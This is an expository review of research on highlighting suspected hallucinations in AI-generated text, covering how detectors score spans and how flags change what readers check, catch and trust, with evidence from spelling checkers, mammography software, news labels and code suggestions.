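# Flagging suspected hallucinations in AI-generated text: effects on what readers check, catch and trust

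## How suspect passages are flagged and how the effect on readers is measured

Hallucination flagging means marking the words, figures or sentences in an AI-generated text that are probably wrong. A hallucination is a generated statement that is false, or that the source it should rest on does not support. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write hallucinations as fluently as everything else, so the wording does little to help readers find them. Checking every sentence against an outside source would find most of them, but few people do that. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model output without verifying it. Using flags takes less effort than checking every sentence, because readers can start with the marked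 passages.

In this research, a span is a continuous stretch of text, from one word to a sentence, that is marked or judged as a unit. The detector is the program, model or person that decides which spans are suspect. A flag is any visible mark that warns of a possible error in a span, usually a coloured highlight or underline. Some interfaces also use a vouching mark, such as a green highlight, for spans that are likely correct or supported.

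Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, illustrate the idea with a one-sentence answer about Marie Curie. The answer gives the wrong date for her Nobel Prize in Physics, which she won in 1903. An interface could show this answer in at least three ways. The scores below come from the paper and run from 0 (confident) to 1 (uncertain). The colours are one obvious way to display them.

| Display | What the reader sees |
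|---|---|
| Plain text | Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. |
| Date flagged | Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in **1901**. |
| Every phrase coloured by score | Marie Curie was a *Polish physicist* (green, 0.08) who won *the Nobel Prize* (green, 0.12) in **1901** (red, 0.81). |

The unmarked version gives readers no reason to check the date before the nationality. Flagging only the date shows them where to look first but tells them nothing explicit about the rest. Colouring every phrase makes the green on "Polish physicist" a sign that the phrase is correct, whether or not the designer intended it.

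### Where a flag comes from

Many detectors start from token probability, the probability a language model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) when generating it. A detector can flag low-probability tokens with almost no extra computation. But a low probability shows only that the wording was hard to predict, and true statements often contain unpredictable words. In the Curie sentence, a token-level method gives "physicist" a middling score because it was a less predictable continuation, even though it is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested a related measure, token entropy, which captures how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly drawn bad span above a randomly drawn good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five models, token entropy reached only 0.57 to 0.60.

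Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and look for disagreement. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 further answers to each question. A second model then judged whether each of the 20 supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim in the original answer. A claim's score is the number of answers that contradicted it divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. If 16 of the 20 answers gave a date for Curie's prize, and 13 of those disagreed with 1901, the score would be 13/16, or 0.81. The calculation uses no outside source. Repeated sampling takes ten to twenty times as much computation as a single answer, so the team trained a small add-on network, SpanUQ, to predict the score from the model's internal activity during a single answer. SpanUQ reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94, against roughly 0.8 for SelfCheckGPT, an established sampling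 method. These comparisons favour SpanUQ somewhat, because the test counted a span as "bad" if the model's own repeated answers mostly contradicted it, and SpanUQ was trained to predict those contradictions.

A detector can also compare the text with a source. This suits summarisers and assistants that retrieve documents before answering, because the source is at hand. The detector looks for statements that the source contradicts or does not support. It can catch even confidently stated falsehoods if the source covers the point and the detector reads it correctly, but detectors often misread. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flagged instances in answers about heart treatment. Only 284 were true hallucinations, while 235 were mistakes by the verifier and 87 involved a discrepancy between sources or between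 versions of a guideline. A flag on a correct span is a false alarm. The detector's precision, which is the share of flagged spans that are wrong, was 47% in this audit.

### What current detectors miss

A wrong span without a flag is a missed error. Recall is the share of wrong spans that the detector flags. It matters at least as much as precision to a reader who plans to skip unmarked text.

The SpanUQ project gives a usable estimate of how well the disagreement method finds errors. Five annotators checked 2,000 spans and had to cite an outside reference for every judgement. Of the 291 spans with a disagreement score of 0.5 or more, 77.7% were wrong, as were 8.6% of the other 1,709. A threshold of 0.5 therefore caught about 226 errors and missed about 147, a recall of roughly 61%. Zhang and colleagues call the missed errors confident hallucinations, because the model repeats the same false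 claim across samples, which keeps the disagreement score low. If all 20 further answers had dated Curie's prize to 1901, the date would have scored zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, which they defined as wrong answers that 15 further samples all matched in meaning. Semantic entropy, a measure of how far repeated answers scatter in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, which is roughly chance or worse. The AUROC for token probability also fell, to between 0.46 and 0.63. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy even when the model had the correct knowledge, so a detector that combined the two signals would still miss them.

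Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors that varied across repeated answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger share of a better model's errors may therefore be ones that disagreement between its answers cannot expose. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters and dates from 2024, and it is unclear how far the pattern extends to the systems of late 2026. On questions where one model made a self-consistent error, a larger model from another developer consistently repeated that error only 9.6% of the time, so a second model can help catch these errors.

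Detectors that check text against a source have different weaknesses. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) ran seven detectors on 6,461 human-annotated examples pooled from six datasets. The best overall span-level F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.518. The detector that achieved it had been trained on data from one of the pooled datasets, and it scored 0.65 to 0.87 on that dataset's tasks but 0.32 to 0.44 on everything else. GPT-5-mini, prompted with reasoning switched on, was more consistent across tasks, but on a set of summaries by ten language models its precision was 0.51 and its recall only 0.36.

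These numbers probably understate what the detector finds. They count tokens, so marking half of a wrong phrase earns half the credit, and some of the human labels are doubtful. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 spans that annotators had labelled as hallucinated. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 spans it missed entirely, and GPT-5.4 classified 64% of them as labelling errors. No human checked these classifications. Most of the remaining misses were subtle departures from the source, such as a claim stretched beyond its evidence or an added detail. Another 7% of the 2,524 attributed a fact to the wrong person or passage. GPT-5-mini is also a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably miss less.

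The effect of a missed error depends on how readers interpret the absence of a mark. Zhang and colleagues warn that readers of a partly highlighted answer may infer that the rest "has been checked, which it has not", and they advise designers to avoid anything that makes unflagged text look verified. Research on news labels describes a related response called the implied truth effect, in which people believe unlabelled items more when some other items carry warnings.

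### What studies measure

The most direct measure is the catch rate, the share of errors in a text that the reader notices, rejects or corrects. It needs to be compared with the rate for readers who have no flags, which varies a great deal with the task. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a picture for six seconds and then a one-sentence AI description of it. The participants knew they had to judge whether the two matched, and half the sentences contained a hallucination. They judged 84.29% of sentences correctly. These conditions are close to ideal for spotting errors, and someone skimming a ten-page report for its conclusions is unlikely to do as well.

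The figure from Zhu and colleagues also mixes two abilities, rejecting false sentences and accepting true ones. Decision accuracy, the share of final answers or choices that are right, has the same problem. Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong, underreliance is rejecting output that is right, and appropriate reliance avoids both. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) separated overreliance from underreliance by giving each of 199 participants six questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A participant who copied every answer would score 50%. A warning that made people suspicious of everything could raise accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, lower it on those it got right and leave the average unchanged.

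Even acceptance is hard to define for longer texts, because a user may keep one sentence and rewrite the next. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes comparing the text before and after the user edits it, for instance by counting the edits or recording which components remain.

Source checking means opening a cited document or searching elsewhere. Earlier work often relied on people's own reports of whether they checked, but Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the web addresses that participants visited. They found that some people always checked and others never did. An average over such a group can hide the effect of a flag that changed the behavior of only the people in between. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges from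 real chatbot conversations in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The user visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. The transcripts do not record clicks on sources, and only 1.33% of the answers contained an explicit web address.

Time is easy to record and awkward to interpret: a faster reader may have wasted less effort or taken less care.

Trust is what people say they feel about a system, and reliance is whether they act on its output. Biswas and Lin similarly distinguish trust as an attitude from reliance as a behavioural choice. Questionnaires capture only the attitude. When Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% slightly lower and 31% much lower. These answers don't show whether the people who lost trust went on to check more. Preference,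 meaning which display people like best or rank as most useful, is separate from both trust and reliance.

These measures can give conflicting results. A flag draws attention to one passage and leaves a reader with limited time less time for the others, so readers may catch more errors in marked text and fewer in unmarked text. False alarms make readers spend time checking correct statements and may teach them to ignore the flags. Readers can come to trust the text less and the tool more, because a tool that flags possible errors seems candid. Preference is the least informative about errors, since people usually rank displays without learning what they missed. *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which usefulness rankings favoured the richest display, although accuracy had stopped rising at a simpler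 one.

### When flags help: a worked example

Suppose a text contains 40 claims, 6 of which are false, and a detector flags 8 of the claims, including 4 of the false ones.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Unflagged | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 6 | 34 | 40 |

Precision is 4 out of 8, or 50%, and recall is 4 out of 6, or 67%. A randomly chosen claim has a 15% chance of being false, while an unflagged claim has a 2 in 32, or 6.25%, chance. It is therefore reasonable for readers to check the unflagged text less closely, but treating it as verified is a mistake because they would miss two false claims. These proportions are plausible. When Zhang and colleagues set aside the fifth of spans that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain, the error rate among the rest fell from 18.6% to 10.5%.

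Whether the reader ends up catching more errors depends on how far that relaxation goes. Flags raise the overall catch rate when

recall × catch rate on flagged errors + (1 − recall) × catch rate on unflagged errors > unaided catch rate.

A weaker detector might have a recall of one third, close to GPT-5-mini's result on the summaries. In a text with six errors, it would flag two. If readers catch 90% of flagged errors, and 50% of all errors when they work unaided (again illustrative rates), they catch an average of 1.8 of the two flagged errors, while an unaided reader catches three of the six. To do better than the unaided reader, a reader with flags must therefore catch more than 1.2 of the four unflagged errors, or 30%. A reader who stays as alert as before on the unmarked text catches 3.8 errors in total. If that reader catches only 20% of the unflagged errors, the total falls to 2.6,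 which is worse than reading without flags.

The condition becomes much easier to meet as recall improves. At the 67% recall in the table above, flagged errors alone give a catch rate of 60%, so the reader would catch more errors than without flags even after ignoring everything unmarked. Skilled readers have much less room for inattention. If they catch 80% of errors unaided and the detector's recall is one third, they must still find more than 75% of the unflagged errors to benefit, so a small lapse in attention is enough to erase the gain.

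The inequality counts only the errors that readers catch. It leaves out the time they spend on false alarms, which make up four of the eight flags in the example, and the true claims they delete because a flag made them look doubtful. To test the inequality, an experiment has to count flagged and unflagged errors separately, because a pooled catch rate can rise even while readers grow careless about the unmarked text.

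## What people miss when a checker stays silent: spelling software, mammograms and news labels

Whether flags help depends largely on how people treat unflagged text. Researchers studied this long before chatbots existed, using spelling checkers, software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and warning labels on news headlines.

A missing flag can lead people to overlook an error in two ways. They may concentrate on the flagged passages and never properly examine the rest. Or they may doubt a passage, then drop the doubt because the checker did not flag it. Hiding the flags until people have read the whole text might get them to examine passages they would otherwise have skipped, but it would not stop them from treating a missing flag as reassurance.

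### Proofreading with a spelling checker

Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues asked students to proofread a one-page business letter, about half of them with Microsoft Word's coloured underlines and the rest without. CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness*, an early press report on the study, gave results for 33 undergraduates. Those with high scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the US college admissions test, averaged 5 errors without the underlines and 16 with them. Students with lower scores averaged 12.3 without them and 17 with them.

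The letter recommended a man named Michael Bales, who "has proven himself in similar rolls". Word suggested changing "has" to "have", apparently because it treated "Bales" as a plural, but it did not flag "rolls", which should have been "roles". A student who followed Word's suggestions would add one error and leave another in place.

The finished study had 33 undergraduates, probably the same ones, and 32 graduate students, for a total of 65 participants. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five that it missed and five correct passages that it flagged wrongly. Word's precision and recall on these items were both 50%, close to those of some hallucination detectors described above. Galletta's team split the students at the median verbal test score and counted each kind of item separately.

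| Items in the letter | Without underlines | With underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Five flagged errors | High scorers did much better than low scorers | Both groups improved, and low scorers caught up |
| Five false alarms | Both groups did about equally well | Both groups did far worse |
| Five missed errors | High scorers did much better than low scorers | High scorers left about twice as many errors as before and did no better than low scorers |

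Word's underlines helped readers when they marked real errors. On errors that Word missed, the better readers lost their whole advantage over weaker readers. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which people who catch most errors unaided lose the most by reading less carefully. Better and weaker readers alike also changed correct text because Word had underlined it.

Galletta blamed inattention, telling CBS News it was "a behavior problem", not a software problem. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, point to another explanation. A good speller who hesitates over a difficult word may take the missing underline as a sign that the word is correct, while a weak speller would have missed the error anyway. Galletta's team counted the errors left in the letter, so the results don't distinguish a student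 who never looked at "rolls" from one who looked and decided it must be fine.

The comparison with generated text is imperfect. Anyone who knows the word "roles" can spot the mistake by reading carefully, but careful reading does not reveal a wrong date. Readers therefore catch fewer hallucinations unaided, so there are fewer that they would start to miss if they read less carefully. On the other hand, people who cannot judge a claim from the text alone have more reason to rely on whether it is flagged. The students had also used Word's underlines for years, and people may be warier of a new detector.

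### Flagging more or flagging less

Most detectors give each span a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors and produces more false alarms. Gadala and colleagues tested whether one setting suits everyone. Their 47 participants, mostly students, each corrected four passages of about 650 words with a simulated spelling checker. It highlighted suspect words in red without suggesting corrections, and participants knew that it could miss errors and flag correct words. Each person corrected two passages, one easy and one difficult, with the checker on a sensitive setting, and two more, again one easy and one difficult, on a more selective setting.

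The researchers chose the highlights so that both settings made the same total number of mistakes on passages of the same difficulty. The last column below shows the average number of errors participants left, counting both misspellings they didn't correct and correct words they made wrong.

| Passage and setting | Misspellings flagged | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
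| Easy, sensitive | 13 of 13 | 9 | 59% | 100% | 6.79 |
| Easy, selective | 7 of 13 | 3 | 70% | 54% | 7.47 |
| Difficult, sensitive | 17 of 17 | 12 | 59% | 100% | 11.6 |
| Difficult, selective | 10 of 17 | 5 | 67% | 59% | 12.0 |

The averages barely differ, but some differences are larger when the results are split by editor skill and passage difficulty. On easy passages, the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting, while the weaker editors did better with the selective one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting and the stronger ones did about equally well with both.

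The evidence for this pattern is moderate. Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether the better setting depended on ability alone, and only one was significant (p = 0.040). That test also measured ability by counting errors in the same four passages. The more complicated pattern, in which both ability and difficulty matter, was significant in three of four tests. Nobody worked without a checker, so the experiment cannot show whether either setting was better than having no checker.

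It does show how much work remains for the reader after an error is flagged. The four passages contained 60 misspellings, and the weaker half of the editors left an average of 38 uncorrected. Only 13 of the 60 had no highlight, so on average at least 25 of the uncorrected words must have been highlighted. The highlight showed which word was suspect but not how to spell it. Similarly, someone who sees a flagged date in an AI answer still doesn't know the correct date, and may need another source to find it.

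Letting people choose their own setting would probably not solve the problem. The 35 participants who had a preference were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting with which they had made fewer errors. Gadala and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people moved an adjustable threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

Years of using a checker could also weaken the skill needed to catch what it misses. In *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, Wei and Nishimoto (2026) gave 88 native English speakers a 50-word dictation test without a checker. The test page then underlined each person's errors in red, and clicking on an underline revealed the correct spelling. Participants then retook the test. Wei and Nishimoto scored metacognitive awareness, meaning awareness of one's own thinking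 and mistakes, as the share of first-test errors that each person looked up and then corrected.

Among people with low awareness scores, those who used spelling checkers in daily life made an average of 7.74 errors on the second test, compared with 3.00 for those who did not. Among people with high scores, the averages were 1.70 for users and 1.04 for non-users. The difference between these gaps was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050).

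This is weak evidence that checkers erode skill. Participants reported their own habits, and poor spellers may use checkers more. The awareness score also depends partly on performance in the second test, the outcome it is supposed to explain. The experiment did not test missing flags, because the page underlined every error. It is still relevant to flag design, because participants clicked on only about 58% of their underlined errors on average, even though every underline was correct.

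### Cancers that the software did not mark

Computer-aided detection software marks areas that may show cancer on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). A British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases found that these marks had no significant effect on how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they called back for further tests. An average over all cancers can hide a drop in detection of the ones the software misses, and the trial included only about 16 of those.

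Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 new cases. Thirty showed cancer, and the software had missed 20 of these, leaving nine unmarked and marking only the wrong places on eleven. Twenty readers from an earlier trial judged the cases with the software's prompts. They caught so few cancers that the researchers then showed the same films to 19 other readers without prompts, to learn whether the cases were just difficult.

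| Cases | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were difficult, but that does not explain the gap between the groups. The researchers told six senior readers where the cancers were and asked how hard each one was to detect. From the answers, the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on the films. When those six cancers were excluded, readers with prompts still caught 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without prompts.

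Alberdi and colleagues had not originally planned the second group, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with prompts also did nine points worse on the correctly marked cancers, though the difference was not statistically significant. If that gap reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves about 16 of the 25 points on the unmarked cancers. Lower qualifications are an unlikely explanation, since 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without.

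Readers had some reason to treat an unmarked case as normal. Those with prompts judged the unmarked normal cases correctly 94% of the time, against 88% for those without. In each set of 60 cases in the original trial, only one or two of the unmarked cases were cancers, while six to eleven were normal. The same habit became dangerous in the new set, where the software marked a smaller share of the cancers and nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers.

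Many readers do not seem to have noticed the fall, though only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. A hallucination detector could also get worse without its users noticing. In Huang and Lane's comparison, the best detector did much worse on material unlike its training data. A user who moved on to such material might see fewer flags and conclude that the answers had improved.

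Alberdi and colleagues thought that missing prompts both reduced search and reassured readers. They had instructed readers to examine the films in the usual way before looking at the prompts. Readers who did so had already searched, so a missing mark could only have changed how they interpreted something they had seen. The original trial also suggests reassurance. Its readers judged every case twice, once with prompts and once without. When they were unsure about a normal case without prompts, they tended to move towards the correct decision with them. The researchers suspected that the missing marks had reassured these readers.

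There is also evidence that prompts can make readers search less. Gadala and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which more false prompts made readers miss more signs of cancer in areas without prompts. This situation resembles an AI answer with flags on several correct statements and none on the false one. The lower catch rate for cancers marked only in the wrong place, 53% against 66%, fits this explanation, although reassurance could also have contributed.

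The effect of skill resembles Galletta's result. According to Gadala and colleagues, a later analysis by Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, found that prompts helped less able readers more, mostly with easier cancers. With difficult cancers, prompts lowered the catch rate only among more able readers.

The percentages can't be applied directly to AI-generated text, because half of the films showed cancer, far more than in real screening, and the researchers deliberately chose cancers that the software missed. A radiologist also has to decide from the image, whereas someone reading an AI answer can often open a source. But the participants read mammograms for a living, so expertise and high stakes do not by themselves prevent the problem.

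### Headlines without a warning label

News experiments better isolate the inference that an unmarked item has passed a check. Participants answer a question about each headline in a series, so they cannot skip those without a label.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) report two such experiments with Americans recruited online. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had recently introduced, on half of the false headlines. The control group saw no labels. The label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average ratings of headlines without a label rose by a tiny but statistically reliable amount, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones.

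The second experiment used a much more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines on social media. A third group saw "FALSE" stamps on some false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on some true ones.

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
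| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, willingness to share an unstamped false headline rose by 6.4 percentage points. Afterwards, 38.3% of that group said they believed the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified. In the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps, the figure was 16.0%, and people were slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than with no stamps at all.

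A short calculation shows why the inference is tempting. Let p be the share of headlines that are true, and c the share of false headlines that receive a warning. If no true headline receives one by mistake, then

probability that an unstamped headline is true = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

In the second experiment, 16 headlines were true and 16 were false, and 12 of the false ones carried a stamp. That left 16 true and 4 false headlines without a stamp, so the probability that an unstamped headline was true rose from 50% to 80%. It was reasonable to trust unstamped headlines more, but doing so also made the four false ones more credible. When 12 of the true headlines were stamped "TRUE" as well, four true and four false ones remained unstamped, and the probability returned to 50%. Pennycook and colleagues derive the same result from a more general model that allows for mistakes by fact-checkers.

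The "TRUE" stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked. Similarly, marking some sentences of an AI answer as verified could make readers doubt correct sentences that are unmarked.

Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than about a third of false headlines carried warnings, the warnings would increase overall belief in false headlines and their spread. This threshold resembles the break-even condition for flags. Based on the averages above, it is about 32% in the second experiment and about 21% in the first, where the implied truth effect was smaller relative to the effect of the warning. Both figures assume that the effects stay the same size however many headlines carry a warning. That is doubtful, because people who know that fact-checkers examine few headlines have less reason to take a missing label as a sign that a headline is true.

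The effect does not appear in every experiment. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2019), Clayton and colleagues found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags did not change how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were. Mixed results are not surprising, given how small the effect was with Facebook's original label. The larger effect came from an experiment that combined a conspicuous stamp with an explanation that three-quarters of the headlines had been checked. Participants in that experiment also only said what they would share and did not actually share anything.

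Wrongly applied labels can also mislead people. In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025, *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*) found that participants relied on warning labels when deciding which news to trust, even when the labels were mistaken. Similarly, Galletta's students changed correct phrases because Word had underlined them.

The implied truth effect could be stronger or weaker in flagged AI text than in a news feed. Fact-checkers never get to most headlines, so a missing label often means only that nobody has checked. A hallucination detector usually scores every span, so an unflagged sentence has passed a test, though perhaps a poor one. Readers therefore have a better reason to believe it is true. But the sentences of an AI answer all come from one model, while headlines come from many publishers. A flag on one sentence might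 therefore make readers more suspicious of the sentences around it, weakening the effect.

### Warning about everything, or highlighting only some of it

A general warning doesn't mark some passages and leave others unmarked. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Six answers were correct, six contained a minor hallucination and six a major one. The researchers had prompted the model to invent the false details. One minor hallucination gave something white a "pale violet hue", and the major version made it neon green and a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies. With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that the responses might contain inaccurate information.

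Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5. The warning lowered the average rating of minor hallucinations from 3.29 to 3.13 and of major ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Ratings of correct answers stayed at about 4.0, so the warning did not lower accuracy ratings for all answers. The share of minor hallucinations that participants rated as inaccurate rose from 25.28% to 31.76%, and the share of major ones from 48.39% to 57.39%. The warning did not significantly change how often participants chose to like or share an answer.

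These gains are modest, though the warning is easy to display and needs no detector. Participants still missed more than two-thirds of the minor hallucinations, and the warning could not show them which detail to check. Nahar and colleagues also note that in other research on misinformation, warnings reduced trust in authentic news, so the finding that the warning did no harm to correct answers may depend on the material. Participants spent only about 15 minutes on the task, and people who see the same sentence under every answer for months may stop reading it.

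Highlighting particular passages again raises the problem of how readers treat the passages left unmarked. *Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) presents a browser extension that uses a language model to highlight faulty reasoning in online comments, such as an appeal to emotion in place of evidence. It also suggests searches and questions. Eighteen people tried it on Reddit discussions. The extension listed its average detection accuracy as 84%, and most participants expressed some scepticism about the extension. One noticed that it had left some unsubstantiated statements unhighlighted.

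The highlights marked fallacies, and whether a comment contains a fallacy doesn't settle whether its claims are true. Three participants nevertheless thought they had treated comments as false because of a fallacy. Readers could also make the opposite mistake and treat comments as true because nothing was highlighted. Users of a hallucination detector that looks only for contradictions with a source could do the same, although an unflagged sentence may still contain another kind of error.

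Lim and colleagues suggest showing only a small summary at the end of the text and revealing the highlights when the reader clicks on it, so that people first read the comments unaided. They have not tested this, and they note that people may resist changing a belief they have already formed. The idea partly responds to one participant's worry that highlights distract people and discourage them from thinking for themselves. The participant said some readers might assume that "just the highlight is the iffy part and everything else is accurate". This was a guess about other people, and the study did not measure whether anyone read the comments that way.

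## Programmers and highlighted code suggestions

Code is convenient for testing flags because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested whether highlighting uncertain parts of AI-written code helps programmers, and knew of no earlier experiment on the question. They compared code without highlights to code with one of two kinds. Low-probability highlights mark tokens the model gave a low probability, an option OpenAI's online testing page already offered. Predicted-edit highlights mark tokens that programmers are likely to change.

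### Why an unlikely token need not be a mistake

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a model generates this Python code:

```python
def add_up(n):
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        result += i
    return result
```

The name `result` could just as well be `total` or `answer`, so the model divides its probability among several names and may give the one it picks only 30%. A flag there would be a false alarm. The mistake is in `range(1, n)`, which stops at n − 1 in Python, so `add_up(4)` returns 6 instead of 10. But `range(1, n)` is very common in Python programs, so the model may well give it a high probability, and the mistake would then go unflagged.

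Programmers need to know which tokens have to change, so Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed an "edit model" that estimates how likely a programmer is to alter or delete each token to get the code working.

### Thirty programmers, three tasks

The participants worked for a large US technology company. Half had used Python for more than five years, and 16 had never used an AI code-completion tool. Each person had up to ten minutes for each of three short exercises from LeetCode, a coding practice site, and saw a different display for each exercise. Everyone received the same suggested code, generated by OpenAI's Codex model. They could run the code and use unit tests, which check whether a program returns the right output for particular inputs.

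For the low-probability highlights, the researchers marked tokens with a probability below 0.694. For the predicted-edit highlights, they had nine other employees correct the suggestions, six per exercise, and marked every token that at least four of the six had changed. These thresholds produced almost equal amounts of highlighting, 205 and 203 characters in total.

| Exercise | Mistakes in the suggestion | Low-probability highlights | Predicted-edit highlights |
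|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether a number has prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5 | Sound method, but syntax from another language and a wrong function name | Missed the obvious mistakes and marked some correct code | Marked the obvious mistakes and a block of unnecessary code |
| Convert a number to base 7 | An extra "0" in every output, and one special case missing | Marked correct words such as `if` and `return` | Marked only the "0" |
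| Find the most common word that is not on a banned list | `List` not imported, `fromkeys` misused | Marked `fromkeys`, a comment and some correct code | Marked exactly the two mistakes |

The predicted-edit highlights were thus close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case because a working tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had yet corrected. The experiment tests how very good flags affect programmers but doesn't show whether anyone can build a detector that produces them.

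### Faster work and better-aimed edits

| Average result | Plain code | Low-probability highlights | Predicted-edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens changed or deleted | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens changed or deleted | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |
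| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |
| People who ranked the tool first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

Programmers were significantly faster with predicted-edit highlights than with low-probability ones (p = 0.003). They were also about 40 seconds faster than with plain code, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The time limit probably reduced the measured benefit, because 70% of participants ran out of time with plain code or low-probability highlights, compared with 44% with predicted-edit highlights.

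The differences in unit tests passed were not statistically significant (p = 0.145). On all three exercises, code written with predicted-edit highlights passed the most tests on average and code written with low-probability highlights passed the fewest, but 30 people are too few to settle whether the highlights made the final code more correct.

Highlighting had a clearer effect on edits. Without it, people changed 46.5% of the tokens that the edit model would have marked; with those tokens highlighted, they changed 64.7%. For low-probability tokens, the share rose only from 23.2% to 26.1%. Programmers did not rewrite code merely because it was highlighted, whereas Galletta's students often changed correct phrases that Word had underlined. One likely reason is that programmers can run the code to check whether a suspicion is justified.

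Participants rated even the predicted-edit highlights only neutral for usefulness. One didn't know whether to delete the marked word, add something to it or distrust the whole line. Across all displays, people with less than a year of Python experience passed 8.3% of the tests, while those with more than five years passed 51.5%.

The overall rankings are harder to interpret because each participant saw each display with a different exercise, and many seem to have ranked the tools by how good the suggested code was. One participant described the low-probability version as "reasonable code and bad highlights".

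### Mistakes outside the highlights

The experiment did not systematically measure what happens to errors that the highlights miss, but the base 7 exercise came closest. The suggested code lacked a special case, and a highlight cannot mark code that isn't there. Deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass every unit test, but the code still failed on that case. Three of the nine people with predicted-edit highlights submitted code with this mistake, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with plain code. Those with predicted-edit highlights submitted it sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 and 7.53. They may have relied too much on the highlights, but the groups are tiny, and passing the tests also gave people a reason to stop.

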